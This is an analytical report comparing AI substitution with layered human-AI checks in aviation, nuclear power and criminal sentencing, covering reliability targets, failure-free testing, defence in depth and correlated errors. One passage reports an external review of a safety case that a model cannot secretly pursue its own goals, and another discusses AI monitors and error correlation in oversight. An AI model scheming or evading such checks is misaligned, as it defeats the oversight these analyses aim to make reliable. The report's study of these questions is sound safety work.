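# Layered checks or replacement: AI and human judgement in aviation, nuclear power and sentencing

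## The question and the three domains

In air traffic control, nuclear power and criminal sentencing, one wrong decision can kill people or take away years of someone's liberty. A controller sees two airliners at the same height on converging tracks and has to turn or climb one of them before they come closer than the rules permit. A reactor operator hears an alarm for falling pressure in the cooling system and has to work out whether the plant is losing water or a sensor has failed. A judge has to set the prison term for a man convicted of burglary for the third time. People make these decisions today, and other people and machines check them. AI systems have begun to play a part, and people disagree about how large that part should become, especially if AI systems turn out to make fewer mistakes than people.

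AI's role in the three domains is modest so far. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses an AI system called SMART to forecast congestion and recommend schedule changes, while controllers remain responsible for separating aircraft (Ryan, *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, 2026). At US reactors, AI assistants search technical, regulatory and operating records for staff (World Nuclear News, *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*, 2026). Some courts use risk assessment instruments, which estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss court, but a human judge still makes the final decision, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's research review, *Man and Machine* (2026).

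### Substitution and layered checks

In this report, substitution means giving a decision to an AI system and removing the human judgement that made or checked it. There is no substitution if a program calculates the safest heading for an airliner but a controller still checks it before the pilot hears it.

With layered checks, several people, machines or procedures must all fail before harm follows. If an air traffic controller misses two converging airliners, a conflict alarm on the ground, collision-avoidance equipment on board or, in clear weather, a pilot looking out of the window may still detect the danger. Sentencing also has layers: lawyers on both sides, guidelines in many places, and a court of appeal.

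Layered checks and substitution can overlap. Three separate programs checking one another with no person involved would be both. Layered checks also do not require a human to have the last word, since the conflict alarm is a machine checking a person. People disagree about the narrower question of whether human judgement should remain one of the layers.

### Four degrees of machine authority

"Using AI" for a decision can mean different things depending on what the machine may do without a person's approval. In the case of the two airliners, a machine that advises shows the controller the conflict and may suggest a heading, and the controller decides and gives the instruction. A machine that acts after approval prepares the instruction and sends it when the controller presses a key. A supervised machine sends the instruction unless the controller stops it. A machine that acts alone sends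 it with nobody in a position to intervene in time.

The step from approval to supervision is probably the biggest, because it changes what happens when the person does nothing. If an air traffic controller is distracted, instructions that need approval are held up, while those that are only supervised go through. Delay can itself be dangerous in aviation, because airliners keep converging while the system waits for approval, whereas a judge who needs another week can usually adjourn.

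Regulators have drawn up scales much like this one but divide the levels differently. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* (2023) has four levels above "AI not used". Level 1 covers assistance that would not affect plant safety, and Level 2 covers recommendations that could affect it and that a person vets and carries out. These two levels differ more in the stakes than in who decides. At Level 3 the machine decides and operates under human oversight, and at Level 4 it does so without any. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, or EASA (2026), starts with information processing that has no link to decisions (Level 0) and moves to assistance (Level 1), automatic decisions or actions under human oversight (Level 2), and automated operation with little or no human intervention in real time (Level 3). Level numbers can't be compared directly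 between the two industries, because a Level 2 system needs a person to carry out its recommendations on the NRC's scale but can act automatically on EASA's.

The upper end of these scales is still mostly planned. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported that EASA's first proposed rules on AI deal with systems that assist people or cooperate with them. The agency did not take up Level 3 until a concept paper of June 2026, including operations in which the human user is remote or absent.

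### Four kinds of automation

In a nuclear plant, the reactor protection system already acts without human approval. It shuts down the reactor when pressure, temperature or some other measurement passes a set limit. This system is a different kind of machine from those in the argument about AI, so the nuclear industry's willingness to trust it with such a serious decision does not settle that argument.

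It is fixed-rule automation, in which engineers specified both the condition and the response in advance. The NRC's strategic plan distinguishes this from what it calls an autonomous system, in which training on data determines both when the system acts and what it does.

Statistical scores are a step away from fixed rules. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which some American courts use before trial, adds up points for nine factors. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, its designers seem to have estimated the weights by logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, and then rounded them to whole numbers. The weights draw on data, but people chose the short list of factors and the simple sum, and a clerk could check the result by hand.

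With trained models, such as neural networks or large collections of decision trees, the data shape the form of the calculation as well. The model can pick up real patterns that no one thought to look for or coincidences in the data, and people often cannot tell which by reading the finished model.

Large language models are also trained models, but they belong in a separate category because they take in and produce free text. A score has only a few possible values, but a language model asked about an alarm can return any paragraph, including a fluent but false one, so a tester cannot list its possible outputs in advance.

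Evidence about one of these kinds of system often does not apply to another. Decades of good service from protection systems provide a lot of evidence about rules that engineers can write out and test one by one, but much less about a trained model. EASA points out that such a model's behaviour is hard to derive from written requirements and depends heavily on its data. According to the FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning, the safety case for such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". Likewise, the worry that a chatbot will invent a precedent has no bearing on a nine-factor points score, which has a different weakness in that it does not account for anything outside the nine factors.

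I think this confusion does the most damage in the public debate about courts, because "AI in sentencing" suggests something modern.

Most of the instruments in use rest on older statistical methods, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could identify only one built on advanced machine learning, at the Pennsylvania parole board. Official terms don't clarify the distinction either. Since an executive order of 29 September 2026, the NRC has been replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its communications, but the new term covers the same technologies, according to the NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) page.

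### How much checking a decision needs

Minor decisions, such as approving a canteen menu, do not need several layers of human and computer checks. Four features of a decision largely determine how much checking it deserves.

The size of the harm, and whether anyone can undo it, determine how much time and money a further check is worth. The time available limits what kind of check is possible. A second opinion is useless if it arrives after the collision, so fast decisions need checks that are automatic or done beforehand. If engineers can test a system on realistic cases, they can find many of its faults before anyone depends on it. Finally, if people can't recognise a wrong answer afterwards, neither the decision-maker nor the checker can learn from it.

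| | Separating two aircraft | Responding to a reactor alarm | Fixing a prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm if wrong | Possibly hundreds of deaths; irreversible | Usually small, at worst a release of radiation; partly irreversible | Lost liberty, or a new crime; an appeal can shorten a term but cannot return time served |
| Time available | Seconds to minutes | Seconds to hours, depending on the fault | Days or weeks |
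| Testing beforehand | Good for ordinary traffic, poor for very rare events | Good on simulators, poor for very rare accidents | Possible for forecasts of reoffending, not for the justice of the term |
| Recognising a wrong answer afterwards | Usually possible | Usually possible | Often impossible |

The aviation and nuclear columns are much alike. Sentencing seems easier in some ways, because there is time to think and each decision falls mainly on one defendant, but it is harder in the bottom row. If a judge gives a burglar four years when two would have been enough, nobody can observe that he would have stayed out of trouble after two. Researchers call a version of this the selective labels problem, in which they can observe whether released people reoffend but not what the people in jail would have done outside. Even for those released, the usual measure is a new arrest or conviction,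 which misses the many crimes that never reach the police.

Better records would not remove the difficulty, because predicting reoffending is only part of sentencing. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi observe that judges ordinarily weigh retribution and deterrence as well. Even if a judge knew for certain that the burglar would steal again, the judge would still have to decide how many years he deserves.

This gives layered checks a different purpose in court. In aviation and nuclear power, they exist mainly because failures are rare and catastrophic, and a second barrier may stop what the first let through. An appeal judge has no equivalent of a crash report to show that a sentence was wrong, but she can examine the reasons for it. This requires someone who gave those reasons and is accountable for them.

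### The thesis and its strongest rival

The thesis examined here is that in these three fields AI should be added to layered checks that include human judgement, and should not replace that judgement merely because it outperforms the average person. US policy for air traffic is already close to this. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy described AI tools that would give controllers information, and promised "a slow roll into the airspace" (Ryan, 2026, *Duffy*).

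The argument for replacement is that if a machine errs less than people do, keeping people in the decision leads to avoidable deaths or loss of liberty. These harms are just as serious when a human makes the mistake. Adding a person to a more accurate machine can even make the results worse than the machine's alone, as simple arithmetic shows.

Suppose the machine gets a share *m* of cases wrong. A human reviewer corrects a share *c* of those errors, but also overrules a share *s* of the machine's correct answers and so spoils them. Together they get this share of cases wrong:

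*m*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *m*)*s*

The reviewer reduces the number of errors only if *mc* is larger than (1 − *m*)*s*, where *m* is the machine's error rate, *c* is the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *s* is the share of its correct answers that the reviewer spoils. In an invented example, a machine is wrong in 100 of 10,000 cases, and a reviewer corrects half of its errors but spoils 2% of its correct answers. The reviewer corrects 50 cases and spoils 198, so the errors rise from 100 to 248. The machine becomes harder for a person to improve on as it gets better. If it is wrong in only 10 cases, a reviewer who still corrects half of its errors must spoil fewer than 5 of the other 9,990 cases to reduce the number of errors.

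The rival view also has evidence behind it, though from bail rather than sentencing. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model in 2018 to predict which defendants would fail to appear in court or otherwise offend before trial. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% at nearly the same rate as those with a risk of 48%. In simulations, the model's decisions cut either the crime rate (mostly failures to appear) by up to 24.7% or the number of people in jail by up to 41.9%. Those are large gains, and a defender of human judgement has to explain why defendants and the public should go without them.

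One possible answer is that the result holds only for that model. When Ben-Michael and colleagues compared judges with the PSA, the points score that courts actually use, the score's recommendations misclassified more defendants than the judges did. But this is an argument against a particular tool, and it would no longer hold if the tool were better.

A more lasting answer is that the arithmetic counts every error as equally bad. A controller who needlessly turns an airliner usually delays the passengers by a few minutes, while one who catches a real conflict may save everyone on board. A reviewer in aviation can therefore be wrong much more often than right and still be worth having. This answer is weaker in court, where a needless override may add a year to a prison term. In every field, the calculation also requires the machine's error rate, *m*, which is hardest to measure where failures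 are rarest.

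## Near-perfect reliability: what it means and how it can be shown

Before anyone lets a machine keep airliners apart on its own, someone has to show that its error rate is very small. Engineers have often built very reliable systems, but it is much harder to show in advance that a particular system is that reliable. For the strictest targets, nobody can show it by testing alone.

### Reliability, accuracy and safety

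Reliability is the probability that a system does its job without failing, for a stated time and in stated conditions. Engineers express it as a failure rate per hour for equipment that runs continuously, such as a flight-control computer, and as a probability of failure on demand for equipment that is needed only occasionally, such as a reactor protection system. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, mention an American air traffic control computer that was allowed no more than three seconds of downtime a year. They doubted that total downtime was the only measure that mattered, because a rare long outage is probably less dangerous than frequent short ones or some kinds of wrong output.

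Accuracy on a benchmark is the share of a fixed set of test cases that a system gets right. Even at 99.9% accuracy, a program that checks for conflicting aircraft once a minute will be wrong about once every 17 hours. Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that the 0.1% of failures are more informative than the score, because a safety claim has to rule them out.

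A benchmark score can also hide inconsistency. Suppose two AI agents both score 90%. One always fails on the same tenth of the cases, so engineers can look for what those cases have in common and avoid using the agent on them. The other fails at random on one run in ten, whatever the case, so its chance of getting the same case right ten times in a row is only about 35% (0.9¹⁰). Small changes to the input, such as a reworded report or a little noise in a radar signal, can also flip a trained model's answer. Testers therefore have to repeat and vary the cases instead of running the benchmark only once.

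Safety differs from reliability. A system can be perfectly reliable and still unsafe if its specification is wrong. A train that stops at every minor fault is unreliable but fairly safe. An aircraft in flight can't stop and wait, which is why reliability and safety are so closely linked in aviation.

### The targets and where they came from

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance on airliner systems, sets the permitted failure rate by how much harm the failure could do. A "catastrophic" failure condition, one that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft, must be "extremely improbable", on the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less. No single failure may cause it, so a manufacturer can't normally argue that one part is so reliable that it needs no backup. The limit is one in 10 million for "hazardous" conditions, which may kill a few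 people or overwhelm the crew, and one in 100,000 for "major" ones, which significantly cut safety margins. EASA uses harmonised terms.

The figure of one in a billion goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, according to the FAA, the British authorities took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, so they set a limit of one in 10 million for all the systems together. They assumed an aircraft had no more than a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided the limit equally among them, which gave one in a billion for each. The figure therefore rests on an old accident rate and two rough guesses. The FAA has kept it because aircraft designed this way have had an acceptable record, but warns that it is not a goal for the accident rate.

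When computers began to replace the mechanical links between the pilot's controls and the wings and tail, the FAA first proposed that the computers, like the wings, should never fail, according to Communications of the ACM's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Engineers could not design to that standard, and in a one-page memo of 1974 the FAA pointed them instead to a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per hour. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft carries many critical systems.

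Nuclear regulators set targets for the whole plant and for its parts. In the United States, the NRC's benchmark for core damage, in which the fuel overheats and is badly damaged, is once in 10,000 years of reactor operation. The protection system has to be reliable enough for the plant to meet such targets. At Sizewell B in England, the protection as a whole was allowed to fail no more than once in 10 million demands.

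Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) also limits the reliability that companies can claim for software. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023) sets the best justifiable claim for a single computer-based safety system at one failure in 10,000 demands. Without a robust justification, the claim should be no better than about three failures in ten. A company's software may well be more reliable than the limit allows the company to claim. At Sizewell B, the case for the rest of the required reliability relied on a second protection system made of simple hardware.

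In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) objected to reading their work as support for any fixed limit of this sort. They thought it absurd to apply the same limit to a protection program of a few lines and a national air traffic system just because both are "software". ONR leaves room for a better figure if techniques improve. The cap of one in 10,000 is best understood as a regulator's caution about current methods, since it doesn't follow from the mathematics.

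### What failure-free testing can support

Suppose a system fails at a constant but unknown rate of *λ* per hour. The probability that it runs for *T* hours without failing is

e^(−*λT*)

If a test runs for *T* hours without a failure, the tester can rule out, at the usual 95% confidence, any failure rate *λ* that would have produced such a run less than 5% of the time. The boundary is where e^(−*λT*) = 0.05, which gives *λT* = ln 20, or about 3. The test therefore supports the claim that the rate is below about 3/*T*, but not that it is below any smaller number.

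For a target of one failure per billion hours, *T* has to be about 3 billion hours. One unit running day and night would need some 342,000 years to reach that total. Testing many units at once shortens the wait, but 10,000 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would still take a century. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

The rule for demands is almost the same. If each demand has a probability *p* of failure, the probability that *n* demands all pass is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and *n* has to be about 3/*p* for 95% confidence. Showing a failure probability of no more than one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. ONR asks for higher confidence, such as 99%, when a company uses these tests to justify a safety system, which raises the number to about 46,000.

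| Target | Highest failure rate | Failure-free evidence needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft system, major failure | 1 in 100,000 per flight hour | 300,000 hours (34 years for one unit) |
| Aircraft system, hazardous failure | 1 in 10 million per flight hour | 30 million hours (3,400 years) |
| Aircraft system, catastrophic failure | 1 in a billion per flight hour | 3 billion hours (342,000 years) |
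| Single computer-based nuclear safety system, ONR's cap | 1 in 10,000 per demand | 30,000 demands |
| Sizewell B, protection as a whole | 1 in 10 million per demand | 30 million demands |

The tests count as evidence only if they resemble real use. ONR wants them drawn at random, in proportion to how often each kind of demand occurs, with no test affecting another. Each test must start with the system in the same state and in the configuration it will have in service. Testers also need a way to decide whether each response was correct, called a test oracle, which ONR warns can be difficult to build. Physics mostly determines the correct response for a reactor trip, but sentencing has no such oracle, so the 3/*T* rule cannot be applied to it.

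Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged in 2011 that cheap computing had made very long tests more practical, and engineers can now simulate far more running time than they could in 1993. But confidence in the results then depends on the simulator and on the oracle, the check that decides whether each output is correct. If the simulator models icing wrongly, it repeats the mistake in every one of a billion simulated flights.

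### Why debugging and a good process fall short

Finding and fixing faults, then projecting the improvement forward, does not appear to avoid the long wait. Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, tried this in their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, using data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one program, the probability of failure per input had fallen from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. They fitted a line to the logarithms of these figures and extended it to a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. The model predicted that 23 bugs had to be fixed, and that finding the last would take about 340,000 years of testing. Across the six programs, the estimates ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years, even on the generous assumption that the line stayed straight down to the target.

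Butler and Finelli found that testing could feasibly show near-perfect reliability in systems that rarely receive input. If a program receives one input a month and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time drops to 16 days. This doesn't help with flight-control computers, which take ten or more inputs a second. But a reactor protection system seldom faces a real demand, which is partly why testers can reach a target of one failure in 10,000 demands. Combining several imperfect programs might also make near-perfect reliability possible to show, but only if they fail independently, and Butler and Finelli thought no feasible test could establish that at such high levels of reliability.

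Littlewood and Strigini explained that debugging slows down because the faults that cause frequent failures appear early, while those that rarely cause failures take longer and longer to find. In the command and control system they examined, nearly twelve times as much testing raised the estimated time between failures less than fourfold. Data from some large systems suggested that about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one.

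Their main argument was Bayesian. An observer starts with a degree of belief about the failure rate and updates it as evidence arrives. For an observer who starts with no knowledge, the probability that a system survives another *t* hours after *t*₀ hours without failure is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, there is an even chance that the system will run for another 1,000 hours without one. To conclude from the same test that it has an even chance of running for a million hours, the tester must have more or less believed that before the test began.

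Such a belief might come from a good development process, but the same kind of reasoning limits how much confidence a process can justify. If a company's method has succeeded in all of its *n* previous projects, and the observer again starts with no knowledge, the probability that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes out of ten, there is still a one in twelve chance that the eleventh product falls short. A National Academies report on dependable software likewise concluded that even an organisation with the best process can produce seriously flawed software. Several kinds of evidence are better than one, but Littlewood and Strigini did not expect combining them to close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

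### What prior evidence can add

Later statisticians tried to make more use of the evidence that exists before testing starts. In conservative Bayesian inference, assessors state only the beliefs for which they have good evidence, then calculate the most pessimistic set of beliefs consistent with those. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) solves a general version of this problem. Its examples of evidence include successful operation elsewhere, detailed analysis of the code for correctness, and the quality of the development process and team.

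The most useful belief is that the software contains no dangerous faults. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, a 2014 proposal, explains that checking for faults gives confidence that they are absent, rather than a direct measurement of the failure rate. From that confidence, an assessor can infer that failure is unlikely.

Let *c* be the assessor's confidence that there is no such fault. If there is one, let each demand fail with an unknown probability *x*. After *k* demands without failure, the probability of getting through *m* more is

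[*c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *x*)^(*k* + *m*)] / [*c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *x*)^*k*]

The cautious assessor uses whatever value of *x* makes this smallest. With *c* at 90%, the software has at least a 97% chance of surviving as many demands again as it has already survived, compared with 50% for the observer who started with no knowledge. But over a period 10,000 times as long as the test, that minimum falls to about 90%, the value of *c* the assessor started with. Over the life of an aircraft type, nearly all the assurance therefore has to come from *c* rather than from the test.

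A high value of *c* is conceivable for a short fixed-rule program, such as one that trips a reactor. But a trained model usually gets some of its test cases wrong, so nobody can claim with any confidence that it is free of faults. If *c* is zero and the assessor has no other strong belief to replace it, the worst-case estimate is useless however many tests the model has passed.

Another approach is to gather the evidence gradually in service. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", a method Bishop and colleagues developed for self-driving vehicles. The operator begins with a limited deployment, and each period without failure justifies a somewhat larger one. This keeps the early risk small, though the first passengers still accept a risk that no one has yet shown to be low. *CUBICS* (2026)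 proposes separate estimates for different situations, so that a good record in clear weather does not hide a poor one in fog. This leaves less data for each situation.

All of this depends on the tests being representative, and often on treating them as independent. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier results in which small departures from independence changed the conclusion significantly.

### What fills the gap, and where trained models strain it

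Regulators rely on more than test results when they approve airliners and reactors. The FAA recognises that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible and accepts "development assurance" instead. Engineers write down every requirement, check that the list is complete and correct, and verify that the design meets it. The worse the possible consequences of a failure, the more rigorous this work has to be. ONR asks for evidence of high-quality production and, separately, for a thorough examination by a team independent of the supplier. For the most important reactor systems, it also expects analysis of the source code and a long trial on site, for example 12 months. In a common position on safety-critical software, nuclear regulators including ONR say it is widely accepted that assessment must cover more than verifying and testing the finished code.

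None of this work yields a number like one in a billion. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that engineers had collected little hard evidence on how well the recommended practices work. Some experts they respected wanted to stop using probabilities for design faults because they thought doing so invited self-delusion. Others used the 1993 argument to defend certifying systems without demonstrating any such probability. Littlewood and Strigini replied that deciding which practices are better already means asking how often the resulting systems will fail. They seem right, although a probability based on weak evidence can do harm if people forget how weak the evidence was.

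The amount of work also depends on someone classifying the danger correctly at the start. A strict standard for critical systems gives no protection if a critical system is misclassified. According to Communications of the ACM, self-certification led to MCAS, the flight-control software at the centre of the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, being treated as not critical to safety.

Trained models make each part of this work harder. An engineer can trace a fixed rule to a particular line of code and a particular test, but cannot do the same for a learned ability such as recognising an aircraft on the runway. This difficulty has led EASA to develop a separate assurance method. Source-code analysis is also much less useful, because the code that runs a neural network is often short and a single input may execute nearly all of it. A tester can therefore execute most of the code while learning almost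 nothing about the model's behaviour.

Other branches of engineering rely on safety margins. A beam that holds twice its expected load will very probably hold the expected load too. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that software generally lacks this continuity, because it fails under particular combinations of events rather than under too much of some measurable stress. A trained model that changes its answer after a tiny change in the input has a severe form of the same problem.

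Service history is the strongest evidence of a conventional system's reliability, but frequent retraining weakens this evidence for AI models. An engineer can examine what changed after a small repair, whereas retraining may alter every weight at once. The old record then counts only if there is good reason to think the new model is at least as safe. If a developer replaces its model every few months, no version builds up a long record.

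Reliability is even harder to show for general-purpose AI systems, because the range of possible inputs has no practical limit. Navaie concludes that no finite set of tests can give comprehensive assurance for them, and treats aviation's one-in-a-billion figure as an analogy, not a target. He takes it to mean that standards of evidence should become stricter as the possible harm becomes worse.

Research on AI safety does not yet follow this consistently. In a pilot study, Navaie examined ten papers on alignment, the problem of keeping an AI system's goals and behaviour acceptable to people. Four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and none cited an independent check of its central claim. The sample is tiny and Navaie alone classified the papers, so the proportions are rough.

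*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports similar gaps in Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals of its own. The company did not publish the risk targets or the quantitative analysis of remaining failures that reviewers would expect for a conventional safety-critical system. It may have done this work internally, but without seeing it, outsiders could not judge whether the argument was rigorous enough for the size of the danger.

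### People are not certified to one in a billion either

No examiner has shown that a pilot makes a fatal mistake less than once in a billion hours. Communications of the ACM puts the required failure rate for flight-control computers at 100 to 1,000 times lower than the failure rate of human pilots. Someone who favours replacement can fairly ask why a machine should have to meet a standard that human pilots have never met.

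The target was meant for failures of the aircraft's systems, not for human errors, and the British calculation behind it attributed nine-tenths of severe accidents to other causes. The FAA does not currently consider it feasible to assign a probability to crew errors. Instead, a manufacturer that relies on the crew to deal with a failure must verify that they will recognise the warning and can reasonably be expected to respond in time. Otherwise, it must change the task or the system. Training, licensing, simulator checks and a second pilot address some of the remaining risk of crew error.

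An examiner can also learn a lot about a pilot from a few hours in a simulator, because people have long experience of how other people learn and fail. For example, a pilot who lands well in a moderate crosswind is unlikely to mistake a river for the runway the next day. Nobody has comparable background knowledge about a new trained model, so passing the same examination would be much weaker evidence that the model is reliable.

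This is a reason to ask for more evidence from a machine, but not to hold every machine to a failure rate of one in a billion. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that a moderately dependable surgical robot could reduce risk, because human surgery is known to fail fairly often. If an AI system took over a pilot's task and all the other protections stayed in place, the pilot's own failure rate would be a reasonable starting point for setting the system's target.

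Even that is difficult to demonstrate. A rate two to three orders of magnitude above one in a billion per hour is between one in a million and one in 10 million. By the 3/*T* rule, showing that a machine achieves this takes between 3 million and 30 million hours without failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, could accumulate those hours in one to ten years, but it would have to carry the system before its reliability was proven. Collecting the hours with pilots still in charge would be much safer.

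A human check can also reduce the evidence needed to show that a system is reliable enough. Suppose an AI system proposes headings to an air traffic controller, and regulators applied the FAA's aircraft scale to it. If the controller would catch a bad proposal in time, the error might count as major rather than catastrophic, and the evidence required would fall from 3 billion hours to 300,000. A hundred units could together run for that many hours in about four months. But the lower target is justified only if controllers do catch the system's errors, including the rare and plausible ones that appear after months of good advice.

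## Defence in depth and the independence of checks

A second check can greatly reduce the testing that each part of a system needs. To show that a single system fails no more than once in 10 million demands, testers need about 30 million demands without a failure. If harm follows only when two systems both fail, one could fail up to once in 10,000 demands and the other up to once in 1,000, and showing this would take about 33,000 failure-free tests in total. Multiplying the two rates gives the same one in 10 million, but only if the systems fail independently, and engineers have found complete independence very hard to achieve.

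The nuclear industry has relied on this reasoning for decades. *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), by an expert group that advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, states that a plant with several independent levels of defence needs only moderate reliability from each part. Parts then fail often enough for engineers to measure their reliability. With fewer levels, or levels that depend on one another, each part has to be more reliable, and past experience provides less evidence that it is.

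### The five levels

The same text describes defence in depth as a "hierarchical deployment of different levels of equipment and procedures" that keeps physical barriers working. A water-cooled reactor typically has four such barriers between its radioactive material and the public: the fuel material, the metal cladding around it, the walls of the cooling circuit, and the containment. The levels of defence are what designers, machines and staff do to keep those barriers intact and to protect people if the barriers fail.

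The IAEA's *Safety of Nuclear Power Plants* (2016) sets out the current design requirements. These cover organisation and behaviour as well as equipment, so an operator's check can be a layer of defence, just as a valve can. The levels follow one another, for example when the cooling system leaks.

| Level | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | Engineers choose well-tested steel and give the pipes a wide safety margin |
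| 2 | Detect and control abnormal operation | An automatic controller corrects falling pressure before the protection system has to act |
| 3 | Control the accidents that designers planned for | A pipe breaks, and the protection system shuts down the reactor and starts emergency cooling |
| 4 | Control severe accidents and limit their consequences | Emergency cooling fails, and operators pump in fresh water from any source available |
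| 5 | Limit the harm from a large release of radiation | Authorities tell residents to shelter or leave, and restrict local food |

People and machines do different jobs at different levels. At level 3, the IAEA wants automatic systems to handle at least the first phase of an accident, which reduces the plant's exposure to human error. At level 4, its approach relies heavily on operators, who may have to use equipment in ways its designers never intended. Severe accidents usually develop slowly enough for staff to work out what is wrong, and trained people can respond to situations nobody fully planned for.

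According to later IAEA guidance, levels 1 and 2 should work well enough that the plant needs level 3 no more than about once in 100 years, and level 3 should fail in roughly one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 of those cases. If the failures are independent, an accident gets past level 3 at most about once in 100,000 to a million years. Nobody could observe that combined rate at one plant, but engineers can gather evidence on each factor.

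The guidance also states that full independence is impossible, because the levels share a containment building, a control room and an operating crew, and one earthquake can strike all of them. It therefore recommends treating independence as a matter of degree. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, the agency added a requirement that levels be independent "as far as practicable", so that the failure of one does not weaken the others.

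### Redundancy and diversity

Redundancy means having more than one of the same thing. A plant with two identical emergency pumps can lose one to a worn bearing and still cool the reactor. The second pump doesn't help if both have the same design error or a technician has reassembled both incorrectly.

Diversity means having different things do the same job. If an electric motor drives one pump and a steam turbine drives the other, a power cut stops only the first. The IAEA distinguishes technical diversity, such as equipment from different manufacturers, from functional diversity, in which the equipment works on different principles or measures different variables. Two makes of pressure sensor are technically diverse, while a pressure sensor and a temperature sensor are functionally diverse.

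Functional diversity gives stronger protection than using different manufacturers. If the engineers who wrote the specification chose the wrong pressure limit, two manufacturers could both follow it and build equipment with the same error. But diversity also means that staff need different maintenance and testing routines for each type of equipment, and the plant loses some of the benefits of standardisation.

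Multiple layers do not provide defence in depth if they all depend on one later step. *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* makes this point about the physical protection of nuclear sites, where barriers detect or delay an intruder but all need someone to respond. More barriers add redundancy in detection and delay, but they do not create an independent level. Five AI monitors that send their warnings to one overworked air traffic controller would have the same weakness.

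### The Swiss cheese model

The best-known model of layered checks is the Swiss cheese model, which the British psychologist James Reason developed around 1990. Each layer is a slice of cheese, and the holes are its weaknesses. An accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up and a hazard passes through. The holes can be "active" failures, such as a controller giving the wrong heading, or "latent" conditions, such as poor training or a confusing display, which may exist for years before they contribute to an accident.

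The Swiss cheese model helps investigators look beyond the last person who made a mistake. Its main weakness is that it shows layers of defence as separate slices, which hides how one layer can weaken another. If a conflict alarm nearly always works, controllers may start scanning their screens less carefully. A budget cut can also weaken training, maintenance and inspection at once. Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies software safety, has long objected that models built on chains of failures leave out such interactions.

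The number of layers is a poor measure of the risk. A safety engineer also needs to know how often the layers fail on the same case.

### How correlation changes the arithmetic

If one check misses a share *p* of hazards, another misses a share *q*, and their misses are independent, then both miss a share *pq*. Radpour (2026) used this rule in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* to defend imperfect AI assistants in laboratories. Other researchers had called current models unsafe for laboratory use because none got more than 70% of hazard-identification questions right. Radpour replied that an assistant can make a person safer without being safe on its own. If a person misses 20% of hazards and an AI independently misses 30%, together they miss 6%.

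This calculation depends on independence. The correlation between two checks' misses, written *φ* (phi), is zero when they are independent and rises as they tend to miss the same cases. It equals the difference between the actual joint miss rate and *pq*, divided by the standard deviations of the two checks' misses, √(*p*(1−*p*)) and √(*q*(1−*q*)). Rearranging gives:

P(both miss) = *pq* + *φ*√(*p*(1−*p*)*q*(1−*q*))

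For Radpour's example, the square root is about 0.183, so each 0.1 of correlation adds 1.8 percentage points to the joint miss rate.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports a measured correlation of 0.41 between the errors of groups of human raters and those of AI models. The correlation between the errors of two models from different companies, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini, was 0.60. The table applies these values to three of Radpour's cases.

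| Person misses | AI misses | Both miss if independent | Both miss at *φ* = 0.41 | Both miss at *φ* = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 6% | 13.5% | 17% |
| 20% | 40% | 8% | 16% | 19.8% |
| 50% (tired, on a night shift) | 30% | 15% | 24.4% | 28.7% |

These correlations only illustrate the effect, because they come from a different task. Shi and colleagues' raters judged matters such as factual accuracy, deception and unsafe plans, and nobody has shown that the correlation between people and AI would be the same when they look for laboratory hazards.

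The effect is still large. In the first row, the person misses 20 of every 100 hazards, and an independent AI catches 14 of those 20. If the correlation is 0.41, the AI catches six or seven of them. At 0.60 it catches only three, and at about 0.76 it catches none.

Radpour recognises that correlated errors are the most dangerous case, but expects an AI adviser's errors to be largely unrelated to lapses of human attention. An AI does not get tired at the end of a shift, which is a good reason to expect low correlation for hazards that people miss through fatigue. The reason is weaker for hazards that are unusual or hard to recognise, since the person and the model may both never have learned about them.
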